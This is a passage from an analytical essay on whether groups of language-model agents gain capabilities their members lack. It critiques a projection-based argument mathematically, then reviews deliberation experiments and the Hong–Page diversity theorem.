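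Evolution is a closer parallel to the checker. A tornado in a junkyard could in principle assemble an airliner, but the expected number of tornadoes needed grows exponentially with the number of parts. In simulations, evolution often finds good solutions in a number of steps that grows only polynomially. Both processes move through possibilities that already existed, but it would be strange to say they are equally able to produce complex things.

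Aaronson's reply to a puzzle about waterfalls suggests a test for claims that an ability was latent. Some philosophers have argued that a waterfall can count as computing anything, even chess moves, if one labels its states in the right way. Aaronson answers that getting chess moves from a waterfall would require a procedure for translating positions into states of the water and back, and that this procedure would almost certainly have to solve the chess problem by itself. The same test applies to the claim that a model had a solution all along and only needed the right prompt. If finding that prompt is as hard as solving the problem, the solution came from the search for the prompt, and the claim about the model is empty.

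The distinction between polynomial and exponential growth is imperfect. Aaronson concedes that an algorithm taking $1.00000001^n$ steps would be much faster in practice than one taking $n^{10000}$. Growth rates also apply only to families of problems, not to a single theorem. By the same arithmetic, a proof of 20 steps would take about a million unaided attempts, which is a lot but probably feasible. The strongest support for the creation reading would be a family of tasks on which the computation the group needs grows slowly while the computation every fair comparator needs grows exponentially.

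### What belongs to the model

Reach measures how often a system succeeds, but Harding and Sharadin argue that ability involves more than success. On their analysis, a model is able to do something if, under some background conditions, such as a particular prompt and sampling settings, it reliably succeeds when it attempts that thing. An output counts as an attempt if that is the best explanation of it, which can be tested by changing the input. Suppose a prompt tells a model to answer 57 to every question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The answer is correct, but it will probably stay the same if 23 becomes 24, so the model wasn't adding. Reach on one question can therefore mislead, and $x$ should normally be a range of problems. In a group, a solver that succeeds because a reviewer's message contained the answer has shown only that it can copy.

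Harding and Sharadin raise a difficulty for their own account. If training worked so well that a model never attempted hate speech under any prompt, the model would seem to have lost the ability, even though it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. They suggest also requiring that the attempt be practically available to the model, and measuring availability by the total probability of the outputs that would count as making the attempt. This brings the account close to reach again, since an ability the model would practically never use no longer counts.

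How the account applies to groups depends on what counts as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its weights and architecture and treat prompts as background conditions. A message from another agent would then be one more background condition, and a model that reliably succeeds after reading such messages had the ability all along, provided the messages don't give the answers away. But Harding and Sharadin also suggest that chaining model calls together in sufficiently complex ways produces a new model, in which case a group would have abilities of its own. They consider the choice of boundary largely conventional, so their account can support either reading.

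*Representation in large language models* (2025) takes up their complaint that evaluators often treat good performance as sufficient for competence and bad performance as proof that competence is missing. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, is more sceptical about competence inside a model. Freiesleben finds it unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning rather than show behaviour that resembles it, and proposes that a capability gets its meaning from its relations to other capabilities and to tests. Reasoning, for example, covers syllogisms, number sequences and planning, and in people it is associated with working memory.

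If Freiesleben is right, the claim that a group has an ability its members lack must rest on a pattern of behaviour across many tasks. A group that proves one theorem has a capability for that theorem, but one proof is weak evidence that the group reasons better than its members.

### Four comparators

In an experiment, the choice of comparator determines what counts as part of the single system. Four comparators are useful, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same group. Suppose the writer and the checker from the forty-step example form a group that can make up to 100 guesses, checks don't count toward that limit, and the threshold is 1/2. The group's reach is then 98%.

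| Comparator | Reach in the example | Did the group create a capability? |
|---|---|---|
| One member with one pass | 9 in $10^{13}$ | Yes |
| One member with the group's whole budget | 2 in $10^{12}$, if any success counts | Yes |
| That member with the group's tools and information as well | 98% if the checker is a program; 2 in $10^{12}$ if it is another agent | No if it is a program, yes if it is an agent |
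| One model playing every role | Anywhere from 9 in $10^{13}$ to 98%, depending on how well the model checks its own steps | It depends on the model |

When a group outperforms a single pass by one member, the extra computation may explain the whole difference. Giving that member the group's full computing budget rules out this explanation, but the group may still have had better tools or more information. The financial report in Tomašev and colleagues' example is probably such a case.

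A stricter test gives the lone member the group's tools and information. If "tools" includes the other agents, the test is uninformative, because it compares the group with itself and the lone member can never do worse. The lone member should therefore get the programs and documents the group had at the start, but not the other members or the messages they wrote along the way.

When one model fills every role, it is unclear whether the group needs different agents at all. Huang and Yang's olympiad pipeline uses the same model as solver and verifier, so its success isn't evidence that different models are necessary. Separate conversations might still matter, because a model that played both roles in one conversation would check its proof with its earlier reasoning in view. Zhang and colleagues withhold that reasoning from their reviewer. To test whether different models help, an experimenter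 should let the lone model start a fresh conversation for each role. To test whether separate conversations help, the lone model should play every role in a single conversation.

Each comparator also needs prompts that suit it. Harding and Sharadin argue that models should be compared under the conditions in which each does best, rather than under identical conditions, because a prompt that helps one model can hold another back. A lone agent given a prompt written for one member of a team may fail for reasons unrelated to working alone.

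Scofield's single agent, which weighs every requirement in one step, is a different comparator from all four. Even a proof that the group outperforms that agent would not show how the group compares with one model playing every role.

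## The projection argument: agents that enforce different constraints

In the most explicit argument for the accessibility reading, each agent repairs one kind of fault. Scofield takes the mathematics from the method of alternating projections, which John von Neumann analysed in 1933 and engineers have since used to reconstruct images and signals. The method searches for a point that meets several conditions by adjusting a candidate to meet each condition in turn, then repeating the cycle.

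### Agents as projections

Scofield represents each draft as a point $x$ in a Hilbert space, which is a space with distances and angles and possibly infinitely many dimensions. An ordinary plane is good enough for following the argument. Agent $i$ accepts the drafts in a set $A_i$ and no others. The set has to be closed, meaning that it includes its own boundary, and convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. The drafts that every agent accepts form the intersection

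$$A = A_1 \cap A_2 \cap \cdots \cap A_m,$$

and Scofield assumes that there is at least one.

On its turn, an agent replaces the draft with the nearest one it accepts:

$$P_i(x) = \arg\min_{z \in A_i} \lVert z - x \rVert.$$

This is the projection of $x$ onto $A_i$. It makes the smallest change that repairs the fault, and it leaves a draft alone if there is nothing to repair. A round in which all $m$ agents act once is the composition

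$$T = P_m \circ \cdots \circ P_2 \circ P_1,$$

where $P_1$ acts first.

Suppose the draft is a point $(x_1, x_2)$ in the plane, and two agents take turns revising it. The first accepts only points with $x_1 = 1$, and the second accepts only points with $x_2 = x_1$. The first agent's projection sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(1, x_2)$, and the second agent's replaces both coordinates with their average. From $(0,0)$, the first agent moves the draft to $(1,0)$ and the second moves it to $(0.5, 0.5)$. The next round goes through $(1, 0.5)$ and ends at $(0.75, 0.75)$. After $k$ rounds, both coordinates equal $1 - 2^{-k}$. Each move breaks the other agent's constraint, but by half as much each round, so the draft approaches $(1,1)$, the only point that satisfies both constraints.

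Scofield's Theorem 5.1 generalises this. For every starting point and every $a$ in $A$,

$$\lVert x^{(k+1)} - a \rVert \leq \lVert x^{(k)} - a \rVert,$$

so no round ever takes the draft further from any fully acceptable draft. Mathematicians call such a sequence Fejér monotone. The theorem adds that every weak cluster point lies in $A$. A cluster point is one that the drafts keep coming back to, ever more closely, and the word "weak" matters only in infinitely many dimensions.

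The inequality holds because projections onto convex sets are non-expansive, meaning they never move two points farther apart: $\lVert P_i(x) - P_i(y) \rVert \leq \lVert x - y \rVert$. Every agent accepts $a$, so no agent moves it, and $P_i(a) = a$. Setting $y = a$ gives $\lVert P_i(x) - a \rVert \leq \lVert x - a \rVert$ for one turn, and a round is $m$ such turns.

Getting the draft into $A$ takes more than this. Imagine an agent that always overcorrects, moving the draft as far beyond its line as it had been short of it. That agent is non-expansive too, and acting alone it would flip the draft back and forth forever. As Behling, Bello-Cruz and colleagues (2024), in *Fejér\*, monotonicity in optimization algorithms*, explain, projections converge because they have a stronger property, firm non-expansiveness. For $a$ in $A$ it amounts to

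$$\lVert P_i(x) - a \rVert^2 \leq \lVert x - a \rVert^2 - \lVert x - P_i(x) \rVert^2.$$

Every correction reduces the squared distance to $a$ by at least the square of the correction's length. The squared distance can't go below zero, so the squared corrections add up to at most its starting value, and the corrections must shrink toward zero. In the example, the squared distance from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ is 2, and the squared corrections are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which add up to exactly 2. A draft that no agent corrects lies in every $A_i$. Theorem 5.1 is therefore sound. It could be slightly stronger, since Behling and colleagues note that the whole sequence converges to a point of the intersection.

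Scofield states emergence formally in Proposition 5.2. If $A$ is strictly smaller than each $A_i$, then $A$ is not the fixed-point set of any individual projection, because the fixed points of $P_i$ are exactly the points of $A_i$. In the example, the first agent acting alone moves $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ and stops there. Proposition 5.3 covers identical agents, for which all the $A_i$ are equal. Projecting onto the same set again changes nothing, so $T = P_1$ and the group does no more than one member.

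Agents in practice repair faults only partly. To allow for this, Scofield gives each agent a convex penalty $\phi_i$ that is zero exactly on $A_i$ and positive elsewhere, and replaces the projection with a proximal update:

$$\operatorname{prox}_{\lambda \phi_i}(x) = \arg\min_z \left[ \phi_i(z) + \frac{1}{2\lambda} \lVert z - x \rVert^2 \right].$$

The first term penalises the remaining fault and the second penalises changing the draft. The step size $\lambda$ sets the balance between them, and a small $\lambda$ gives small edits. If the penalty is infinite outside $A_i$, the update is the projection again. In Theorem 6.2, the agents take turns with step sizes $\lambda_k$ that shrink from round to round, where $\sum \lambda_k$ is infinite and $\sum \lambda_k^2$ is finite, as with $\lambda_k = 1/k$. The draft then converges to a minimiser of the total penalty $F = \phi_1 + \cdots + \phi_m$,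 provided one exists. *Incremental Gradient, Subgradient, and Proximal Methods for Convex Optimization* (2015) explains why the steps must shrink, but not too fast. A constant step gets the draft only to within a distance of the optimum that depends on the step size, while if the steps shrink too fast, the draft may stop before it reaches the optimum.

### One agent that takes the constraints in turn

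The single agent in Proposition 5.2 knows one constraint. It's no surprise that an agent who looks only at $x_1$ fails to settle $x_2$. A more informative opponent is one agent who holds the whole list and works through it, applying $P_1$, then $P_2$, and so on to $P_m$. Its draft after one pass is

$$P_m(\cdots P_2(P_1(x)) \cdots) = T(x),$$

which is the group's draft after one round. The two agree after every turn and from every start, so no theorem about $T$ can favor the group. What the theorem does support is factoring, that is, repairing the constraints one at a time. It gives no credit to there being several agents.

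Scofield partly anticipates this, and answers that however complicated a single agent's reasoning is, its visible behaviour amounts to a single update operator. That is true, but $T$ is a single operator as well. The formalism gives no reason why one model can't or won't go through the list and so apply $T$ alone. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) defines a composite loop, in which a text passes through a fixed series of prompts such as generate, critique and revise. All the calls can go to the same model. Nobody would call this a society of agents, but it is formally the same as Scofield's round.

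The proof of Proposition 5.2 also contains a slip. Scofield shows that $A$ is not the fixed-point set of any single projection and concludes that no individual operator "admits $A$ as its invariant set". But a set is invariant if the update never leads out of it, and $A$ is invariant under every $P_i$ because no agent alters a draft that everyone accepts. A single member cannot correct the drafts outside $A$ that pass its own check. The proposition holds in this weaker form, but it then nearly restates the assumption that each member checks less than the group does.

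### Joint updates have the same fixed points

Scofield's case against the single agent therefore depends on section 5.4 of the paper, where the agent handles all the constraints in one step. Scofield models this as

$$S(x) = \operatorname{prox}_f(x), \qquad f = \lambda_1 \phi_1 + \cdots + \lambda_m \phi_m,$$

with positive weights $\lambda_i$. Because the penalties are added together, the argument goes, the agent may accept a violation of one constraint in return for an improvement on another. Its fixed points "may lie outside $A$", or the update may collapse a large region of acceptable drafts into one preferred point.

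On the paper's own assumptions neither can happen. Combettes and Pesquet (2020), in *Fixed Point Strategies in Data Science*, give a test for proximal updates: $p = \operatorname{prox}_f(x)$ exactly when

$$\langle y - p,\; x - p \rangle + f(p) \leq f(y) \quad \text{for every } y,$$

where the angle brackets denote the inner product. At a fixed point $p = x$, so the inner product is zero and what is left is $f(x) \leq f(y)$ for every $y$. So the fixed points of the joint update are exactly the minimisers of $f$. Now $f$ is a sum of terms that are never negative, which means it is zero only where each $\phi_i$ is zero, and that is exactly on $A$. If $A$ is not empty, the minimum of $f$ is zero and the set of minimisers is $A$.

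The factored update has the same fixed points. Combettes and Pesquet state the general result, that a composition of projections leaves unchanged exactly the points that every one of them leaves unchanged, as long as there are any. Hence, when $A$ is not empty,

$$\operatorname{Fix}(S) = A = \operatorname{Fix}(T).$$

There is no trade-off between constraints at a point of $A$, because every penalty is already at its minimum and relaxing one constraint cannot lower the penalty for another. The joint update also leaves each point of $A$ where it is, so it does not collapse the region.

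Repeated joint updates also reach $A$ from a starting point outside it. The simplest kind moves the draft to the average of the agents' projections. On the two lines, starting from $(0,0)$, the averages are $(0.5, 0)$, then $(0.625, 0.125)$, then about $(0.69, 0.25)$, and they converge to $(1,1)$. Averaging takes 31 steps to get within 0.01 of $(1,1)$, each computing both projections, while the factored update takes 8 rounds. If any point within 0.01 of $(1,1)$ is acceptable and the limit is ten rounds, the factored system has a reach of 1 and the averaging system has a reach of 0, even though their fixed points are identical.

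This is probably the projection picture's most useful contribution to the accessibility reading, but it isn't what Scofield proves. It also depends on the step size and the angle between the constraints. If the single agent takes proximal steps with $\lambda = 100$, where each penalty is half the squared distance to a line, it gets within 0.01 in two steps, although each step is harder to compute because it has to solve for both constraints together. The factored update can also be very slow. *Algorithms and Convergence Results of Projection Methods for Inconsistent Feasibility Problems* (Censor and Zaknoon, 2018) reviews a theorem by Bauschke and Borwein that relates the speed of alternating projections to the angle between the sets. For two lines in a plane, each projection after the first multiplies the distance to the crossing point by the cosine of that angle, which is 0.71 at 45 degrees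 and 0.99985 at one degree. At one degree, halving the distance takes about 4,550 projections, more than the number of turns in any dialog between agents.

### An example with no common solution

Scofield works one example out in full. Three agents have the penalties

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12 (x_1 - 1)^2, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12 (x_2 - 1)^2, \qquad \phi_3 = \tfrac12 (x_1 + x_2 - 1)^2,$$

so they ask for $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 1$ and $x_1 + x_2 = 1$. No point satisfies all three, because the first two requests force the sum to be 2. The intersection $A$ is empty, and Theorem 5.1 does not apply.

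Theorem 6.2 still does, since the total penalty $F$ has a minimiser. Setting the derivatives of $F$ to zero gives

$$(x_1 - 1) + (x_1 + x_2 - 1) = 0, \qquad (x_2 - 1) + (x_1 + x_2 - 1) = 0.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $x_1 = x_2$, and then $3x_1 = 2$. The minimiser is $(2/3, 2/3)$, which Scofield calls the emergent solution. Each coordinate is 1/3 too small and their sum is 1/3 too large, so the solution misses every agent's requirement by 1/3. Section 5.4 criticises single agents for this same kind of compromise.

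Scofield also states that the cycle of proximal updates has $(2/3, 2/3)$ as its fixed point. With a constant step $s$ it doesn't. Suppose a round starts at $(t, t)$. The first two agents move each coordinate to

$$u = \frac{t + s}{1 + s},$$

and the third agent, whose penalty involves only the sum, moves both to

$$t' = u - \frac{s(2u - 1)}{1 + 2s} = \frac{u + s}{1 + 2s}.$$

At a fixed point $t' = t$. Substituting for $u$ and multiplying out gives $t(1+s)(1+2s) = t + 2s + s^2$, and therefore

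$$t = \frac{2 + s}{3 + 2s}.$$

There is only one fixed point, because the first two updates together shrink all distances by the factor $1/(1+s)$ and the third never increases them. For $s = 1$ it is $(0.6, 0.6)$, and each coordinate approaches 2/3 only as the step size goes to zero. The agents don't agree there either. In each round, the first two agents move the draft from $(0.6, 0.6)$ to $(0.8, 0.6)$ and then to $(0.8, 0.8)$, and the third moves it back to $(0.6, 0.6)$.

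Very large steps turn the updates into exact projections, and the round then ends at $(0.5, 0.5)$. This fully satisfies the constraint of the agent who speaks last, while the other two are each off by 1/2. If the agents speak in the order 1, 3, 2, the round ends at $(0.5, 1)$, which satisfies agent 2's constraint. Scofield writes that the order of turns affects the speed and the path but not the invariant sets, which is true only when the constraints are compatible, and these are not.

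The single agent in the example ends up at a different point for a simpler reason. Scofield has it minimise $F(x) + \mu \lVert x \rVert^2$ with $\mu > 0$, and the added term pulls the draft towards the origin. Both coordinates of the minimum equal $2/(3 + 2\mu)$, which is 0.4 for $\mu = 1$ (the paper prints $2/(3+\mu)$). None of the three agents has such a term. If a fourth agent with the penalty $\mu \lVert x \rVert^2$ joins the group, the group converges to the same point as the single agent, provided the steps shrink. Without the term, the single agent's joint update converges to $(2/3, 2/3)$ at any constant step size. Starting from the origin with $s = 1$, both coordinates are 0.5, 0.625 and 0.656 after the first three steps.

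When constraints conflict, the joint update therefore finds the compromise more reliably than the factored one. This is consistent with mathematical results that Censor and Zaknoon trace back to 1967, when Gubin, Polyak and Raik showed that, under mild conditions, cyclic projections onto sets with no common point settle into a cycle. In 1983 Censor, Eggermont and Gordon proved for linear equations that this cycle approaches a least-squares compromise as the correction steps shrink. Combettes showed in 1994 that averaging the projections leads to such a compromise without shrinking the steps.

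When the constraints are not linear equations, the cycle can be rather arbitrary. In *There is no variational characterization of the cycles*, Baillon, Combettes and Cominetti (2011) proved that with three or more sets, no function has minimisers that are always the limit cycles, so we can't describe the outcome as the best point by some fixed standard. Mathematicians hoped that weakening the corrections would restore the least-squares answer for convex sets in general, but *A counterexample to De Pierro's conjecture* (2018) showed that it doesn't always do so.

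### When separate requests could help

Scofield acknowledges several of these limits in Section 9.2, including that the guarantees weaken when updates are noisy or inconsistent, and that one agent may dominate the others. The section also states that with an empty intersection "convergence to a stable solution is impossible". This is too strong, since Theorem 6.2 gives convergence to a compromise, and it is hard to reconcile with an example whose intersection is empty.

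The argument has a repaired version worth taking seriously. Language models trade requirements off against each other and respond to pressures that no one listed. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models trained on human feedback adapt their answers to their users' stated views. Such a pressure doesn't vanish on $A$, so the proof that the joint update has the right fixed points no longer applies. Scofield's added term $\mu \lVert x \rVert^2$ can represent this pressure.

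In the two-line example, let a single agent minimise

$$\tfrac12 (x_1 - 1)^2 + \tfrac12 (x_2 - x_1)^2 + 0.05\,(x_1^2 + x_2^2).$$

A model asked to meet both requirements at once settles at about $(0.84, 0.76)$, which breaks both, although $(1,1)$ satisfies them perfectly. Suppose that a model given only one narrow requirement enforces it exactly and ignores everything else. Taking the requirements in turn then leads to $(1,1)$. Under these assumptions, asking for one requirement at a time succeeds where asking for both at once fails, even if the same model answers every request.

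The argument assumes that narrow requests remove the outside pressure, which is doubtful. The agents are typically copies of the model that gave the compromised answer, so whatever distorted that answer may also distort every turn of the dialog. Suppose each agent projects the draft exactly onto its constraint, and after each projection the draft moves 10% of the way back to the origin. A round that starts at $(t,t)$ then ends with both coordinates at $0.405(1 + t)$. Even this small pull makes the group settle at about $(0.68, 0.68)$, well away from the solution.

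A user can also protect a requirement without splitting up the work. Censor and Zaknoon describe a 1999 method by Combettes and Bondon that divides the constraints into hard ones, which the answer must satisfy, and soft ones, whose violation the method minimizes. A single process can therefore treat legality as a hard constraint while also considering cost.

Convexity is another idealisation, since text halfway between two valid contracts may well be invalid. Without convexity, a series of locally sensible repairs can get stuck, which is the situation Hong and Page's model of diverse problem solvers addresses. Scofield's space, like Wiggins's universe of concepts, contains every solution from the outset, so Scofield's model can't count as evidence against the creation reading.

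### Whether role-playing models behave like projections

Some systems implement this kind of mathematics by design. The AI company Sakana AI presented one, Sheaf-ADMM, at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. It divides a problem into overlapping pieces and gives each to an agent, which proposes a local solution and then resolves conflicts with its neighbours. ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers, is related to the projection methods. Sheaf-ADMM's agents each see part of the problem, whereas Scofield's all see the same dialog, and their coordination rule is built in. It is an open question whether anything like a projection describes what a language model does when prompted to act as the legal expert.

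A projection is the same operator in every round, so an agent's constraint must stay fixed. Boresta and colleagues tested something close to this with three agents running the small model Qwen3.5-4B as intake staff, provider and scheduler at an outpatient clinic. Each agent rated the importance of patient waiting time, provider idle time and provider overtime from 1 to 9, then revised its ratings over three rounds after seeing the others'. The role descriptions stayed in the prompt throughout. For each agent under four conditions, the researchers measured whether it gave more relative weight to its own role's criterion than the other two agents did. At first, it clearly did in all 12 comparisons. After the agents exchanged numbers, this was still clearly true in 3 comparisons and had clearly reversed in 6. When they also exchanged arguments, it was clearly true in only 1 and had clearly reversed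 in 3.

The record of the arguments suggests that this happened because the agents responded much more to one another than to the facts their roles were supposed to guard. In the second and third rounds, 96% of valid turns cited another agent's argument. When the researchers had raised the clinic's average waiting time, only 9% of valid turns mentioned that figure.

In a second experiment, agents chose between pairs of emergency department plans, and their choices depended largely on which plan was listed first. The plans' outcomes improved the prediction of new choices for only two of six combinations of model and role. A projection depends only on the draft, so this order effect is further evidence against treating the agents as projections. But the agents in both experiments were stating preferences, not repairing a shared draft to meet a checkable requirement. A legal reviewer applying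 a statute may be more consistent than a scheduler with a vague goal of efficiency.

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, provide evidence about the outside pull. Three copies of a model sat in a ring, ranked possible diseases for a list of symptoms, and revised their probabilities over five rounds after reading one neighbour's answer. Pokharel and Dantu fitted the rule

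$$x_i(k+1) = x_i(k) - \alpha\,[x_i(k) - x_j(k)] - \beta_i\,[x_i(k) - b_i],$$

where $x_i$ is agent $i$'s list of probabilities, $x_j$ is its neighbour's, and $b_i$ is a hidden "anchor" that attracts the agent whatever its neighbour writes. For comparison they fitted two older rules, one in which agents only move towards their neighbours and one in which each is also drawn back to its own first answer. Neither can take a probability outside the range of the agents' initial answers.

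With Llama-3.1-70B, the probability of the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above that range in 77% of the runs. On runs left out of the fitting, the anchor rule explained 44% of the variance in the step-by-step changes, compared with about 5% for the older rules. With Qwen3-32B it did no better on average than the simpler rules, and with gpt-oss-20b it did far worse. Pokharel and Dantu note that the positive result comes from one model and that they inferred the anchor without finding it inside the network. Where such an anchor exists, it works like the 10% slippage above, and it need not lie in $A$. Llama, the model with the clearest anchor, ended on the correct disease least often, in 43% of the runs.

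Whether updates bring drafts together seems to depend on the prompt. Tacheny repeatedly fed a model's output back to it and tracked the meaning with sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar sentences close together. The texts settled around a stable meaning when the prompt asked for a paraphrase, but their meaning kept shifting when it asked for a negation. Tacheny remarks that one cannot verify that prompt-driven text transformations satisfy the kind of bound that classical stability theorems require. Non-expansiveness is such a bound. Texts can also settle without satisfying a requirement, since a loop of paraphrases checks nothing, and one wrong digit can invalidate a budget while barely changing its embedding.

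Better evidence would come from tasks with requirements that a program can check and at least one known draft that meets them all. If a role acts like a projection, then:

- Running it twice in a row changes nothing the second time, and it leaves a draft alone that already meets its requirement.
- Two similar drafts given to the same role come out no further apart than they went in.
- No turn increases the distance to a fully acceptable draft. Counting the satisfied requirements would not reveal this: in the two-line example the count stays at one after every turn, while the draft closes in on $(1,1)$.

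The distance has to be fixed in advance, because a researcher with enough freedom to choose it could make almost any sequence of drafts look convergent.

Pokharel and Dantu's procedure shows how to go from single turns to whole dialogs. An experimenter would estimate each role's operator from isolated turns, compose the operators to predict complete group runs not used in the estimates, and compare the prediction errors with those of a rule based on averaging or anchors. Tacheny's composite loops would be a natural place to start, because he defined them but ran only single-prompt loops.

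The theory also makes predictions that can be tested without measuring distance. Copies with the same role should add nothing after the first has acted. One model that takes the roles in turn should do as well as the group when both have the same number of calls. If the requirements conflict, the final draft should favor the requirement of the agent that acted last, so changing the agents' order should change which requirement the draft meets.

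## Diverse problem solvers and local optima

An older model, from Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), doesn't need the convex sets that Scofield's projections require. It treats a problem as a landscape, a set of candidate solutions that each have a fixed value. A searcher moves to another candidate only if its value is higher. If the searcher can't find an improvement, the current candidate is a local optimum for that searcher, even if much better candidates exist elsewhere. Searchers with different methods have different local optima, so a group whose members take turns improving one candidate can get stuck only at a candidate that is a local optimum for every member.

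### Six points on a ring

Suppose six points on a ring, at positions 0 to 5, have the values 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 and 9. One searcher jumps two places clockwise whenever that raises the value. From position 0 it moves to position 2, where the value is 5, and stops because another jump would lower the value to 4. A second searcher follows the same rule but jumps three places. It stays at position 0 because a jump would lower the value from 3 to 2. If the two take turns, the first moves from position 0 to position 2, and the second jumps from there to position 5, which has the highest value on the ring, 9.

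A single searcher with both jumps makes the same two moves as the pair and also gets stuck at position 4, where the value is 4, because neither jump leads to anything better. Adding a searcher that moves one place at a time solves the problem. The table covers all six starting positions.

| Searcher | Values at which it gets stuck | Average final value | Chance of reaching 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump of 1 | 3, 5, 9 | 6.67 | 1/2 |
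| Jump of 2 | 4, 5, 9 | 6.83 | 1/2 |
| Jump of 3 | 3, 4, 9 | 5.33 | 1/3 |
| All three, taking turns | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| One searcher with all three jumps | 9 | 9 | 1 |

If only 9 is acceptable and the threshold is 0.9, the group has a capability that none of its members has. The group has no advantage over the comparator in the last row.

Taking turns can also give worse results. Hong and Page point out that how a group works together affects how often it ends up in each place where it can get stuck, but not where those places are. When the searchers with jumps of 2 and 3 work as a pair, they average 8.17 if the first starts and 7.33 if the second does. From position 1, for example, the jump of 3 leads straight to the 4 where both are stuck. If the two search independently and keep the better result, they average 7.5, which is better than taking turns when the second searcher starts but worse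 than when the first does. Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020), in *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, made this comparison in simulations and with human participants, and found that the better method depends on the individuals' skill and the complexity of the problem.

### The theorem

Hong and Page's theorem compares a random group with a group of the best individuals. Let $V(x)$ be the value of candidate $x$, $x^*$ the single best candidate, and $\varphi(x)$ the point at which searcher $\varphi$ stops when it starts from $x$. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

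- Searchers are competent. They never make things worse, so $V(\varphi(x)) \geq V(x)$, and a second run from the stopping point changes nothing, so $\varphi(\varphi(x)) = \varphi(x)$.
- The problem is difficult: every searcher fails to reach $x^*$ from at least one starting point.
- The searchers are diverse: for every $x \neq x^*$, some searcher has $\varphi(x) \neq x$.
- One searcher has a higher average than all the others.

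The three searchers on the small ring meet all of these. The theorem compares two groups of $N_1$ searchers. One is drawn at random, with repetition allowed. The other consists of the $N_1$ searchers with the best individual averages from a separate, larger draw of $N$. According to the theorem, with probability one there are sizes $N_1 < N$ for which the random group outperforms the group of the best.

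The proof has two steps. First, a large enough random group contains every kind of searcher, so it always reaches $x^*$. Second, if $N$ is large enough, the best $N_1$ searchers are all copies of the single best one, and copies add nothing because running the same searcher again doesn't change the result.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argues that the theorem is little more than a restatement of its assumptions. In her example, each throw of a die picks one of six kinds of searcher. Fifty throws almost certainly produce all six kinds (the chance is about 99.9%), while the best fifty out of 10,000 throws are almost certainly all copies of the best kind. Unsurprisingly, a group with all six kinds does better than fifty copies of one. Thompson adds that an employer would have to clone job applicants to apply the theorem.

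She also showed that the theorem is false as Hong and Page stated it. If two candidates have equal value, one searcher may move from the first to the second and another may move back. The diversity assumption then holds because some searcher always moves, but none reaches a higher value. Requiring all candidates to have different values fixes this. In *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, Romaniega (2023) found a similar gap in the last assumption. Two different searchers can tie for best even when all values differ, which Hong and Page thought was impossible. In Romaniega's example, the two tied searchers together solve the problem from every starting point, so no random group can beat them.

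Romaniega proves a version without copies or random draws, in which the whole population outperforms its best member under the assumptions. The winning group here clearly includes the best member. Romaniega also objects to the assumption that copies are useless, since a competent person with more time would usually improve on a first answer, and several could divide the work. This objection is especially strong for language models because their output is random, so a second copy that reads the first one's draft may well change it.

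The replies to Thompson mostly concern how much this matters. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) report in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* that Page found the problem with ties easy to work around, and that Daniel Kuehn argued that the remaining criticisms do little to undermine how political theorists use the result. Barrett (2025) also thinks, in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, that critics have been too quick to call the theorem irrelevant to real democracies. A simple proof is not a problem for the accessibility reading. The more serious limitation is that the theorem compares a full set of methods with one method, not with a single searcher who has the full set.

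### The simulation

Hong and Page's simulation applies the theorem's idea in a less extreme setting, with two groups of ten agents and no cloning. It uses a ring of 2,000 points with random values between 0 and 100. Each agent has an ordered list of three different jumps of 1 to 12 points, so there are 1,320 possible agents. An agent works through its list repeatedly until none of the three jumps leads to a higher value, and its score is its average final value over all starting points. In a group, each agent continues from where the last one stopped.

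In one typical run, the best agent scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so the individuals differed little. Over 50 trials, the ten best agents together averaged 92.56 and ten random agents 94.53. With jumps of up to 20, the averages were 93.52 and 96.08. Hong and Page attribute the random groups' advantage to the similarity of the best agents, which gives their group fewer distinct ways to escape a local optimum.

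Thompson reproduced these results but denied that they illustrate the theorem, because the ring usually violates the diversity assumption. An agent at the second-highest point can improve only by moving to the highest point, and can do so only if that point is within the next 20 places. On a ring of 2,000 points, the chance of that is about 1%. Otherwise, all 6,840 possible agents get stuck at the second-highest point.

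Thompson also doubted that diversity was the cause. Hong and Page measured diversity by comparing two agents' lists place by place, and groups that Thompson built to maximise this measure did worse than the typical random group. She attributed the random groups' success to randomness, which often improves algorithms. Grim and colleagues disagree, because groups they built without any randomness, to cover as many different jumps as possible, clearly outperformed the random ones.

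Their explanation seems right, because a group's jumps determine where it can get stuck. Hong and Page's measure counts the lists (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different, yet agents with these lists get stuck at the same points.

Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, found that ten random agents had all twelve jumps between them in nearly half of the cases. Such a group checks everything that any agent could check. With twenty random agents, the chance of a complete set rises to about 96%. Hong and Page's average for groups of that size is 94.72, barely higher than for ten. A lone searcher with all twelve jumps would get stuck at the same points as a group with the complete set, but the simulation limited every individual to three jumps. Thompson makes the point more strongly, arguing that an algorithm that checks all 2,000 points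 beats every group that can miss the maximum.

### When skill beats diversity

Grim and colleagues found that an agent's success on one random ring does not predict its success on another, so the "best" agents are mostly lucky. They therefore built smoother rings by assigning random values only to some points and joining them with straight lines. When the average spacing between these points exceeded about four places, groups of the best agents outperformed random groups, but only slightly. At a spacing of six, they scored 0.760 against 0.756 on a scale from 0 to 1. On such rings, agents that did well once tended to do well again.

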